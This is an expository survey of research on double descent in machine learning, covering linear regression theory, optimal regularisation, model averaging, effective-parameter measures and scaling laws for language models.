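All of these theories assume fairly regular inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, asked what happens to minimum-norm linear regression if someone may choose the inputs freely. They kept the number of samples fixed and revealed one feature at a time, each drawn from one of two distributions:

- a standard Gaussian
- an equal mixture of three Gaussians, centred at zero and at the same distance on either side of it

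Beyond the threshold, revealing a Gaussian feature can make the error fall, and revealing a feature drawn from a suitable mixture can make it rise. The sequence of features can therefore be chosen to give the error curve any number of peaks and to set the position of each.

Below the threshold, adding a feature never lowers the error, whatever the distribution of the data. This follows from the set-up and does not refute the classical U-curve. As in the basic formula, the rule depends only on the features revealed so far, so a small model has no bias for extra features to reduce. When the rule also depends on hidden features, a first descent can occur, as it does for a = 5 in the table above.

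They also proved that adding a single feature below the threshold can raise the average error by any amount if the feature's values fall in very narrow clusters. With 10 samples, there is a 1 in 59,049 chance that every training value of the new feature falls in the middle cluster, close to zero. Least squares then divides the noise by these tiny values, so its prediction for a new input from an outer cluster is very wrong. Narrowing the clusters raises this error, and therefore the average, without limit. Because the increase comes from such a rare case, almost no actual training set would show it.

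The theorems beyond the threshold matter more, because they rule out any proof that linear regression must produce a double descent, or a U, without assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues add that complicated curves are rare outside deliberately constructed examples. They infer that the familiar shapes arise from typical data combined with the training method's bias toward certain solutions, in a way that is not yet well understood.

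The peak at p = n is better established than the rest of the curve. The constructions control the error away from the threshold, and the theorem that the smallest singular value is lowest at p = n holds for any data. But Li and Sonthalia's examples show that the curve can be highest elsewhere. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) points out that most theories of the peak had dealt with specific linear models with little or no regularisation.

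### Networks whose first layer is trained

The exact results for random features do not carry over directly to a network that trains both layers, because its parameter count grows much faster. With d inputs and d hidden units, such a network has about d² parameters, or a million when d is 1,000. At that size, a theory that assumes a few samples per input dimension describes a network with a few hundred times as many parameters as samples. Studying the peak, where the two numbers are about equal, requires the number of samples to grow in proportion to d².

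Lazy training is one way to reach this scale, because it turns the network into a linear regression with p features, each measuring the sensitivity of the output to one weight. Hastie and colleagues suggest replacing these features with Gaussian ones that have the same variances and correlations. This substitution is known to give the right error in several models, including one of their own with strongly nonlinear units, but it fails for some networks and data sets. Adlam and Pennington extended their decomposition to the lazy version of a network with one hidden layer. Montanari and Zhong's evidence for the peak in such networks comes from simulations.

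Lazy training leaves out feature learning, which is the main reason to train the first layer. A random-features network with fewer than about d² hidden units can learn only the linear part of a rule, so the theory describes a second descent towards a linear predictor. Zhao (2026) likewise writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features.

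An experiment by d'Ascoli and colleagues shows where the lazy theory stops working. They trained five-layer networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with each image reduced to ten numbers, and averaged the outputs of 20 networks. If initialisation variance causes the second descent, the error of the averaged output should be flat beyond the threshold. With a large output scale, which makes training nearly lazy, it was roughly flat. With a scale ten times smaller, the error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width, even though the wider networks varied less from one another. d'Ascoli and colleagues tentatively attribute this to feature learning, which is stronger in the narrower networks.

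For networks that do learn features, the known results are less complete. Montanari and Urbani's approximate theory describes when overfitting begins during training. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) examines two-layer networks that learn from a teacher by stochastic gradient descent, and separates the input directions that affect the teacher's output from those that don't. Training also changes the student's weights along the directions that don't, which adds variance to its predictions. In the linear theory, the harm comes from directions that the training inputs hardly cover, whereas here training itself creates the unevenness between directions.

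When the researchers froze the weights along the irrelevant directions, the student predicted better. This identifies a source of error but is not yet a practical method, because it requires knowing which directions the teacher uses. It also suggests that such a network has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than its H × d first-layer weights, so comparing p with n may be misleading even in a two-layer network. The result concerns variance in general and does not establish the location or height of the test error peak.

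## What removes the peak, 2020 onwards

Most exact theories of the peak describe models trained with little or no regularisation. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that the best possible penalty on large weights removes the peak in one kind of linear regression. They found similar results in experiments with random features and convolutional networks.

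### How the best penalty works

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared misses on the training set plus λ times the sum of squared weights. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with a variance of one in every direction, a linear rule of strength r² and noise of variance σ². Least squares divides the noise along each direction by the singular value s. Ridge multiplies it by s/(s² + λ) instead, which is close to 1/s when s is large but shrinks to zero as s does. The average squared error along one direction is then

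(r²λ²/p + σ²s²) / (s² + λ)²

The penalty that minimises the total error is λ = pσ²/r², whatever the number of samples. With this penalty, the error along the direction simplifies to

σ² / (s² + λ)

With a well-chosen penalty, the error starts at r²/p when s is zero and falls steadily as s grows. Without a penalty, the error is also r²/p when s is zero, but it jumps to σ²/s² once s is slightly above zero. A new sample that reveals only a little about a direction can therefore greatly increase the error of an unpenalised model, while a well-penalised model's error does not rise.

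To complete the proof, Nakkiran and colleagues used the standard result that adding a row to a matrix never lowers any of its singular values. Each new sample adds a row, so with the best penalty it can't raise the expected test error. This holds for every linear rule and for any n and p, not just in the limit of large models. They proved the same for every penalty stronger than the best one.

The table applies the formulas to the earlier example with 100 parameters, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, for which the best penalty is 20. The columns with a penalty use an approximation for large models.

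| Samples, n | Excess error, no penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 20 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 100 | Infinite | 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

A penalty a hundred times too weak leaves a clear peak. One ten times too strong removes the peak, but with 200 samples it gives nearly twice the error of no penalty. A model can therefore be poorly tuned even when its test error shows no peak. Similarly, in simulations in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025), the peak at n = p remained with a penalty of 0.00001 and shrank greatly with one of 0.1.

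Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that larger models are never worse if each has the best penalty for its size. In this theorem, part of the rule is hidden from the model, as in the work of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. Less of the rule is hidden from a larger model, so it needs a weaker penalty. In the earlier example with 40 samples and 100 features, the best penalties remove the peak, giving a test error of about 0.98 with 20 features, 0.92 with 40 and 0.66 with all 100. They barely improve the largest model, which has an error of about 0.67 without a penalty.

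### Where the proof stops

The proof requires inputs that vary equally in every direction and noise that is the same everywhere. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example that breaks these conditions. In 98% of cases the input is (1, 0) and the target is exactly 1. In the other 2% the input is (0, 1) and the target is +20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty for each sample size, the expected test error is below 8.157 with one sample and above 8.179 with two. Since 8 of that error is unavoidable noise, the excess error rises by about 14%. The clean direction needs no penalty and the noisy direction needs an extremely strong penalty, but ridge applies the same penalty to both.

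For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances and ordinary noise, they conjectured that well-tuned ridge regression still never gets worse with more data. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved this for almost any relationship between inputs and targets, but only in the limit where the number of samples n and the number of parameters p are large, so the proof does not cover small data sets. They also assumed that the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same as p/n changes.

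Nakkiran and colleagues also ran experiments on cases the theory doesn't cover. In the linear regression with 30 inputs, whose test error peaks at both 15 and 30 samples, the best penalties removed both peaks, although here the best value depended on n. Tuning the penalty also removed the peak in random-features models trained on Fashion-MNIST, whether they varied the number of samples or the number of features.

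Five-layer convolutional networks that had shown double descent on CIFAR-100 without added label noise still had a peak when trained with too little weight decay. With the best weight decay at each width, test error was "largely monotonic" as width increased. But no single value was best for all widths, so a researcher who tunes weight decay on one network and reuses that value on a larger one may still see a peak.

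### Averaging over many solutions

Patil and Du's proof uses the average of many fits, each the minimum-norm solution for a random subset of the training data. For large models, they showed that this average behaves like ridge regression on all the data, with a penalty that grows as the subsets shrink. With more data, we can keep the same subset size and draw a greater variety of subsets, so the best such average does not get worse. Ridge regression with the best penalty therefore does not get worse either.

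A single fit of the earlier 100-parameter model to all 100 samples has an infinite average error. A minimum-norm fit to 64 of the samples has an excess error of about 0.73, because it has well over one parameter per sample and so lies beyond the peak. Fits to different subsets of 64 make partly different mistakes, which cancel when the fits are averaged. Averaging many of them lowers the excess error to about 0.36, the same as with the best ridge penalty.

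Bayesian averaging uses the whole training set for every fit. It weights each possible setting of the parameters by its probability, given the data and a prior, an assumption made in advance about which settings are plausible. At n = p, the one exact fit may need enormous parameter values, while many settings with much smaller values fit almost as well and dominate the average. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a suitable Gaussian prior, the Bayesian average is exactly the ridge solution with the best penalty.

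A deep network has too many possible parameter settings to average over them all, so researchers average over a sample. Wilson and Izmailov compared two ways of doing this in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). SWAG, which averages over settings near a single trained solution, reduced double descent. MultiSWAG, which averages over settings near several separately trained solutions, removed it, even when many labels were wrong. Geiger's group had already found that averaging 20 networks flattens the error beyond the threshold.

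### The compression account

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, asked which part of the test error such averages remove. They measured it by cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This is also the length of an ideal code for the labels based on the network's predictions, so results about data compression apply. They proved that the excess test loss of a fully trained network is at most the sum of four terms:

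- **Approximation and shift:** the change in the network's excess loss when data from the real source replace data from the closest source that the network can express.
- **Batch regret:** the worst-case loss of the best possible predictor that doesn't know the true parameters.
- **Prior cost:** the extra worst-case loss due to the choice of prior.
- **The gap to the Bayesian average:** the extra loss from using one trained network instead of the average, in the worst case.

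Batch regret can't explain the second descent, because it never falls as a network grows, provided the larger network can express every function that the smaller one can. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the descent came from the gap between the trained network and the Bayesian average. To test this, they trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. For each width, they compared eight networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with an average over eight runs of a noisy version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The noise keeps the weights moving, so that over a long run they visit different settings roughly in proportion to their probability. The test loss had a clear peak near the threshold for the SGD networks but not for the SGLD average.

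They then made every label random. The best prediction is now a probability of 1/10 for each class, which gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.303. The network can make this prediction with its last layer set to zero, so the approximation term is zero. At width 14, near the peak, the SGD networks had an average loss of 8.659, while the SGLD average had a loss of 2.303. A network would have a loss of 8.659 if it gave every correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The SGD networks had memorised random labels and made confident predictions from them, while the SGLD average stayed close to a uniform guess.

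This is good evidence that relying on a single trained network causes much of the peak, but the SGLD runs differ in more than averaging. They also include a Gaussian prior, which acts as a weight penalty, and their noise hinders an exact fit. A control that averages ordinary SGD networks separates these effects better. With 20% random labels, the share of wrong answers fell steadily with width when Cheng and Spiegel averaged 32 or 64 networks. With all labels random, the test loss for an average of 16 networks still had a peak, but a smaller one. Plain averaging therefore helps, but it can require many networks.

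They did not measure the individual terms of the bound for deep networks, and they could not prove that their SGLD runs sample the true Bayesian average. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the average's loss by at most 0.019.

Averaging also explains the double descent of random forests, one of the examples Belkin and colleagues gave. In the usual experiment, a single decision tree grows until it fits the training data, and then the researcher enlarges the model by adding more trees and averaging their predictions. Cheng and Spiegel repeated this on 10,000 handwritten digits and found that the test loss peaked near the point where one tree fits the data and dropped sharply once they added trees.

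### Learners that show no peak

Some methods have no peak even without a separate penalty. Loog and colleagues gave two examples, the linear support vector machine and the perceptron of optimal stability, which both look for a wide margin between two classes. A plausible reason is that such methods don't have to match exact targets. At n = p, least squares has a single exact fit, while a margin classifier only has to satisfy inequalities. Many boundaries usually satisfy them, and the classifier picks the one with the smallest weights. But inequalities alone aren't enough to prevent a peak, since Spigler's group found one in deep networks trained to satisfy them.

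Principal component regression can remove the peak by running a linear regression on only the k directions in which the training inputs vary most. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) analysed this method for data in which many noisy features reflect a few hidden variables. As long as k is no larger than the number of hidden variables, the regression never divides by the small singular values that noise produces, so the peak disappears. A larger k increases the variance, and keeping every direction gives minimum-norm regression, which has the peak.

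The result also depends on the data. Huang, Hogg and Villar found that the method avoids infinite error for some data models, but it may not for others. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, mentions an earlier analysis of principal component regression that found double descent.

Loss functions matter as well. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, studied networks that predict how long it takes until an event such as death. For many people in such data, the study ends before the event happens, so the exact target is unknown. They simulated 3,500 people, with no event recorded for about 55% of them, and trained four kinds of network at increasing widths without regularisation:

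| Network | Test loss beyond the threshold |
|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | Peaks, then clearly falls, but stays above its first minimum |
| DeepSurv | Rises sharply, then drifts down slightly |
| Nnet-Survival | Rises sharply with no lasting fall |
| N-MTLR | Keeps rising |

The test error of Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR has no peak because it rises and doesn't come back down. Liu and colleagues proved that none of the four networks can reach its lowest possible training loss with finite weights. In DeepSurv, for example, outputs must differ by about log(1/ε) for the loss to get within ε of that minimum, so the weights grow as long as the loss keeps falling.

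This can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to PC-Hazard too. Cross-entropy also lacks a finite exact fit, yet convolutional networks trained with it show a clear second descent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the PC-Hazard loss flattens quickly enough for training to settle near an exact fit. In the two networks whose loss keeps rising, they think different time intervals pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. They present this as a conceptual framework, not a proof.

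### Engineers and the peak

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar found the peak in a common engineering problem, reconstructing a large system from a few sensors (*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, 2026). Engineers first use past data to find a small number of patterns, called modes, that capture most of the system's variation. They then estimate the current strength of each mode from the sensor readings. Each mode's strength is an unknown and each sensor supplies an equation, so the threshold is where the number of modes equals the number of sensors. Many methods use as many sensors as modes, because that is the smallest number that determines a solution.

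The researchers tested this on 1,727 weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 points. They used 100 modes and up to 200 sensors, and tried all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random sensor placement, noisy or exact readings, real maps or maps built from the 100 modes alone, and reconstruction with or without a penalty. With carefully placed sensors and no penalty, the error at 100 sensors rose to about ten times the normal variation of the data. With random placement, it exceeded a hundred times that variation. The error also jumped earlier, at 24 sensors, because the 24th was in a place where the modes hardly vary.

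They describe the peak as a "pathological signal" that enters an "amplifier". The signal is anything outside the 100 modes, such as sensor noise or finer temperature patterns, and the amplifier is the division by small eigenvalues. When they removed both the noise and the finer patterns, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. This matches Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments on ordinary regression.

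A penalty based on the expected noise and on the past variation of each mode removed the peak in every combination. When the researchers varied its strength, weak penalties left a peak, and excessive ones gave a smooth curve with a higher error, as in linear regression. They conclude that the order of magnitude matters more than the exact value. Some kinds of modes have no known variances, so engineers can't construct this penalty for them. They can instead choose a number of sensors away from the threshold. With 100 modes, the error had a local minimum at about 80 sensors, so going from 100 sensors to 80 could improve the reconstruction.

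Using fewer sensors did not work in a second application, a simulation of a wave equation. The simulation uses the reconstruction at every time step, so errors accumulate. Several simulations with about as many sensors as modes diverged. For this application, the researchers recommend a tuned penalty or more sensors than modes.

### Is the peak only a lack of regularisation?

These results suggest that a lack of regularisation causes the peak. A suitable penalty removes it in linear regression, random-features models and sensor networks, and nearly removes it in the convolutional networks tested. Early stopping often has the same effect. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the finding to lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. With the best lasso penalty, the error increases steadily with p/n rather than peaking.

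The weakness of this view is that it assumes the best penalty. In the same work, the error of both ridge and lasso can still rise and fall when the penalty is fixed. The best penalty depends on the noise and on the strength of the rule, which nobody knows in advance. It can even be zero or negative, as *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research. A negative penalty enlarges the weights, which can help when other features of the model already shrink them too much.

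The usual way to find a good penalty is cross-validation, which trains the model repeatedly on parts of the data and tests each version on the rest. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) presents a method for ridge regression that takes less computation. It estimates the penalty directly from the data and, for large data sets, reaches the lowest error that any ridge penalty can achieve. Deep networks have no such formula, and searching for a good penalty can take a lot of computation, which is also a concern when setting the weight decay of large language models.

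Regularisation can also cause a rise. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, analysed networks with a penalty on the products of weights along each path from input to output. The error bounds still rise and fall with width because the penalty has to be so strong in small networks that it shrinks their outputs too far. Yu proved that using the same penalty at every width cannot remove this rise without losing the theory's guarantees. The result applies only to this method and does not explain the peak in unregularised training.

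Missing regularisation is a good explanation of why the peak is visible, but not of why it occurs where it does. The peak's location depends on the small singular values near the threshold, which are there whether or not a penalty limits their effect. These small values also matter in practice, because many people train models with default settings, as Yan and colleagues did when they found peaks in linear discriminant analysis.

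## Whether parameter count measures complexity, 2020 onwards

The classical U-curve plots test error against a model's complexity, but most plots of double descent use the number of parameters instead. If larger models beyond the threshold are less complex than those at the peak, the second descent doesn't contradict the U-curve. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that this is true of decision trees, boosting and linear regression on random Fourier features, three kinds of model in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent.

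### Two ways to add parameters

A decision tree sorts each input into a leaf through a series of yes-or-no questions, then predicts the average target of the training samples in that leaf. The number of leaves serves as the parameter count, and it can't exceed the number of samples. Belkin's group therefore increased the number of leaves to a limit of 2,000, then averaged up to 20 such trees. Test error began its second descent when the averaging started.

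Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 handwritten digits, varying the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error either followed a U or fell and levelled off. Adding more trees of a fixed size only lowered it. Double descent appeared only when they joined one curve to the other, and they could move or remove the peak by changing the tree size at which they began averaging over more trees.

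Boosting, which trains small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, gave the same result. Belkin's group had added trees until the training error was almost zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. On a genomic prediction task and on synthetic data, *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) also found double descent in tree-based models only when model size increased in both ways.

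Linear regression seems to have just one way to grow, which is to add features. But Curth and colleagues proved that beyond p = n the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a procedure with two steps:

1. Find the n directions in which the training inputs vary, without looking at the targets.
2. Fit n weights along those directions by ordinary least squares.

The number of fitted weights therefore stops growing at n, and further features only improve the directions. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping only the k directions with the most variation. Test error fell and then rose as k increased, and fell as they added features at a fixed k. They produced several peaks by alternating between increasing k and adding features, and they also found second descents in models that never fitted their training data.

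For trees and boosting, this is strong evidence that the curve comes from the design of the experiment. The evidence is weaker for linear regression, because anyone who keeps adding features and uses the minimum-norm solution will see the test error peak at p = n without choosing to switch methods there. Keeping fewer than n directions is principal component regression, a form of regularisation, so the experiment shows only that regularisation can move the peak.

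### Effective parameters

Curth and colleagues then looked for a better measure of complexity. All three methods predict with a weighted sum of the training targets:

f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

Statisticians call such a method a smoother. If the noise in the targets has variance σ² and the weights don't depend on the targets, the prediction has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Copying a single target gives a sum of 1, while averaging ten targets equally gives 0.1. For a set of m inputs, Curth and colleagues define

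effective parameters = (n/m) × Σⱼ [s₁(xⱼ)² + … + sₙ(xⱼ)²]

where the outer sum runs over the m inputs. A method that averages the k nearest samples has n/k effective parameters. Least squares with p < n has exactly p at the training inputs, which is the reason for the name.

Statisticians had traditionally calculated this count at the training inputs. There it can't explain a second descent, because any model that fits its data exactly copies each training target, which makes the count n whatever the model's size. Curth and colleagues calculated it at new inputs too. The table gives both counts for the earlier example with 40 samples and 100 Gaussian features, of which the model uses p. At new inputs, the average count is np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it.

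| Visible features, p | Effective parameters at training inputs | Effective parameters at new inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 40 | 41 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.67 |

The model with all 100 features is simpler than the one with 20 when measured by the count at new inputs. If we sort the rows by this count, test error falls from 1.04 to 0.67 and then rises to about 25, in a rough U. Curth and colleagues found that ordering models by this count also gave a U-shaped error curve in all three of their experiments when the task was to tell one digit from the rest.

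However, the folded curve has two branches. Models with 20 and 80 features have almost the same effective count, but the larger one has about half the test error because its features capture more of the rule. Curth and colleagues similarly found that adding trees or features lowered the effective count and, at every setting of the other quantity, lowered the test error.

The distinction between old and new inputs may also explain why statisticians trusted the U-curve for so long. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) points out that much of the older theory measured error at the training inputs, where all exact fits have the same error and a second descent is impossible. At new inputs, the usual trade-off between bias and variance can fail even for a method as simple as averaging the nearest neighbours. In a simulation with 100 samples, averaging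 more neighbours, up to about ten, reduced both. The nearest sample can be quite far from a new input, so copying its target doesn't give the lowest bias.

### Extending the count to neural networks

In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximated a neural network's output as a weighted sum of the training targets by adding up the effects of all the training steps. A small step changes the output at x by approximately the gradient of that output times the change in the parameters. With squared error, the change in the parameters is a weighted sum of the errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ). The targets therefore enter every step linearly, and adding up the steps gives a total weight for each target. For a network trained on 1,000 digits, the approximation error was negligible when the learning rate was small.

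In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, test error showed double descent as the networks grew. The effective parameter count measured at the training inputs rose throughout, while the count measured at new inputs fell beyond the interpolation threshold. The two counts also diverged during grokking, in which a network's test error improves long after it has fitted its training data.

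This is the best evidence that the argument applies to neural networks, but it covers only small ones with a single output. The calculation requires the gradient at every training and test input for every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks. The weights on the targets also depend on the targets, because different targets would have changed the course of training. The count therefore only approximately measures variance, as Allerbo and Schön also note for decision trees.

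### Effective dimensionality

An older measure counts how many combinations of parameters the data determine. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied it to double descent. They start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each of its eigenvalues λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction in the space of parameters. The effective dimensionality is

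Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. A direction with an eigenvalue far above z counts as almost 1, and one far below z as almost 0. With z = 1, the eigenvalues 99, 1 and 0.01 add up to about 1.5 dimensions.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and estimated each network's effective dimensionality from 100 eigenvalues. Once the training loss was near zero, effective dimensionality fell as the networks got wider. It closely followed the test loss, although it was calculated from training data alone. They also varied the depth of convolutional networks. Among networks with equal parameter counts and low training loss, the wide, shallow ones had higher effective dimensionality and higher test loss than the deeper ones. This is direct evidence that parameter count alone is a poor guide to test error.

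The measure tracks test loss only among models that nearly fit their training data. It also changes if we rewrite a network's parameters without changing its output, for instance by rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit, so it can compare only networks parameterized in the same way.

Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't fall once p exceeds n. The formula supports this objection, since adding a feature to a linear regression never lowers an eigenvalue, so the sum can't fall when z is fixed. Maddox and colleagues nevertheless plot a falling effective dimensionality for a linear model with 200 samples, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure noise features. Because the formula can't produce that fall with a fixed z, the fall must depend on some other detail of the calculation.

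### A preference for simple solutions

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the three, made a broader case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that a model can be as flexible as we like if it also prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

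Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a line, this model fits a line, and it uses higher powers only when lower ones can't fit the data. In simulations of three problems at various sample sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

Wilson suggests that extra parameters have a similar effect in neural networks. As a network grows beyond the threshold, flat solutions, whose parameters can change without much effect on the loss, take up a larger share of the parameter space and become easier to find. They are also usually easier to compress. In some experiments, guessing parameters at random until the loss was low produced good solutions, which suggests that the preference for such solutions doesn't come only from gradient descent.

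Long-established theory connects compression to test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers on new data is at most

training error + √[(K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model, given its architecture. The number of parameters doesn't appear. The condition is demanding, though. With 50,000 samples, the second term is below 10 percentage points only if K is less than about 1,400 bits. More refined bounds of this type have guaranteed, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

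Wilson's claim that double descent isn't special to deep learning is well supported, since linear models also show it. He considers other properties more distinctive of deep learning, above all the ability to learn which inputs are similar for a given task. His explanation of the second descent in networks is less certain. He acknowledges that flat solutions don't always predict better and that it is still unknown why larger models prefer compressible solutions.

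The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had interpreted the second descent similarly in 2019. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he shared the intuition of Nakkiran and colleagues that only a larger network can fit the training data exactly in more than one way, so he took the second descent as evidence about which functions training tends to select. In a follow-up that year, *Inductive biases stick around*, he concluded that among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler. The result mattered to him because he expected simplicity to favour mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal.

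Commenters on the follow-up disputed this. Rohin Shah doubted that double descent occurs in most realistic settings and expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit their data anyway. John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, and that a function can be one without being the other. The later measures support his objection, because a low effective parameter count means that predictions average over many noisy targets. It doesn't indicate whether the trained model has a short description or searches for anything.

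### A measure based on feature similarity

In 2026, Allerbo and Schön proposed a measure that disagrees with effective parameters about some of the same experiments. They compare the lists of features φ(x) and φ(x′) that a model computes for two inputs. If the lists point in nearly the same direction, the model has to treat the inputs alike, and if they are perpendicular, it can treat them independently. With θ for the angle between the lists, the complexity is

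1 − average of cos²θ over pairs of inputs

For p independent Gaussian features with equal variance, this is 1 − 1/p, or 0.9 with ten features and 0.999 with a thousand.

In a network whose features change during training, φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Allerbo and Schön then average the complexity over all training steps, giving more weight to those that reduce the loss more.

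| Model | What Allerbo and Schön increased | Double descent with their measure on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Features | Remains |
| Random forest | Leaves, then trees | Remains |
| Neural network | Hidden units | Disappears |
| Boosting | Maximum tree depth | Disappears |

The disagreement is clearest for forests. Allerbo and Schön proved that averaging more trees raises their measure of complexity, by an amount that depends on how much the trees differ, whereas the effective parameter count at new inputs falls. Both results can be correct because feature similarity measures the range of functions a model could produce, while effective parameters measure how strongly one trained model responds to noise in its targets.

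The result for neural networks also depends on how training steps are weighted. Complexity usually rises during training while the reductions in loss get smaller, so the late, complex stages receive little weight. Networks often fit noise in those stages, so a different weighting might change the result.

### Explanation or redescription

Allerbo and Schön also object that the effective parameter count practically contains the test error, so using it rules out double descent by construction. This is largely right for linear regression, where the count at new inputs equals n/σ² times the part of the test error that comes from fitting noise, so the two must peak together. Plotting test error against the count is therefore close to plotting the error against one of its own parts.

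Even so, calculating the count doesn't require test targets or, in linear regression, training targets. Researchers can therefore find the position of the peak in linear regression before collecting any targets. Transtrum (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, does something similar by dividing the error into three parts. One dominates when the model has too few parameters, another when there are too few data, and the third, generalised aliasing, in between. The key parts depend only on the type of model and the choice of sample points, so researchers can use them to design experiments. In linear regression, such predictions work because the inputs determine the singular values.

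Neural networks offer no such shortcut, because their features depend on training.

| Measure | In linear regression beyond p = n | What the calculation needs for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Rises | The architecture |
| Effective parameters at new inputs | Falls | The whole training run and some unlabelled new inputs |
| Effective dimensionality | Doesn't fall if z is fixed | The trained network and its training data |
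| Feature similarity | Rises | The features throughout training |

Researchers can calculate the last three measures only after training the network, and by then they can measure its test error directly. An easier way to locate the peak, based on the idea of effective model complexity, is to check where the training error reaches zero. The feature-similarity measure can't locate the peak in linear regression because it doesn't depend on the number of samples, which affects where the peak occurs.

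A measure taken after training can still help someone choose between models when labelled test data are scarce. Curth and colleagues used effective parameters to choose settings for boosted models that all had zero training error. They call the evidence that this works anecdotal.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) use a parody to show that matching a known curve proves little about a measure. They rounded the parameters of trained networks and counted the prime numbers among them. This count, which uses no test labels, tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking. They conclude that an explanation has to predict something beyond the results that inspired it.

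The account based on small singular values meets this standard, because it correctly predicted that removing any of three factors would shrink or remove the peak. Curth and colleagues' account partly meets it, because they correctly predicted that the peak would move when they changed how a model grew. For deep networks, the evidence for effective parameters and effective dimensionality is still mostly that these measures follow the test error curve.

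### Whether the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that double descent deserves attention as a problem in its own right. They argue that ordinary regularisation and early stopping usually remove it, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. In their view, its value lies in testing broader theories, such as the bias-variance trade-off, and in by-products that are useful elsewhere. Their examples include using different learning rates for different layers and extending effective parameters to neural networks, an extension they helped develop.

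This reasonably describes large networks trained with care, but the peaks in linear discriminant analysis and in the sensor problem of Klishin and colleagues show that it is too broad for machine learning as a whole.

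## Language models trained on limited data, 2022 onwards

A language model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Its test loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions on new text. In most published plots, this loss falls smoothly as models grow, without a peak. The exceptions come from experiments where the training text is scarce or repeated many times.

### Why the usual curves have no peak

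Researchers describe how loss depends on size with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and use to predict larger ones. The standard example is the Chinchilla law of 2022. For p parameters and t training tokens it is

loss = E + A/p^α + B/t^β

where the other letters are positive constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, interpret E as the part of language that no model can predict, the second term as the cost of a model that is too small, and the third as the cost of too little text. Neither cost ever rises, so a curve of this form can't have a peak. It fits ordinary training runs well because they stay far from the interpolation threshold.

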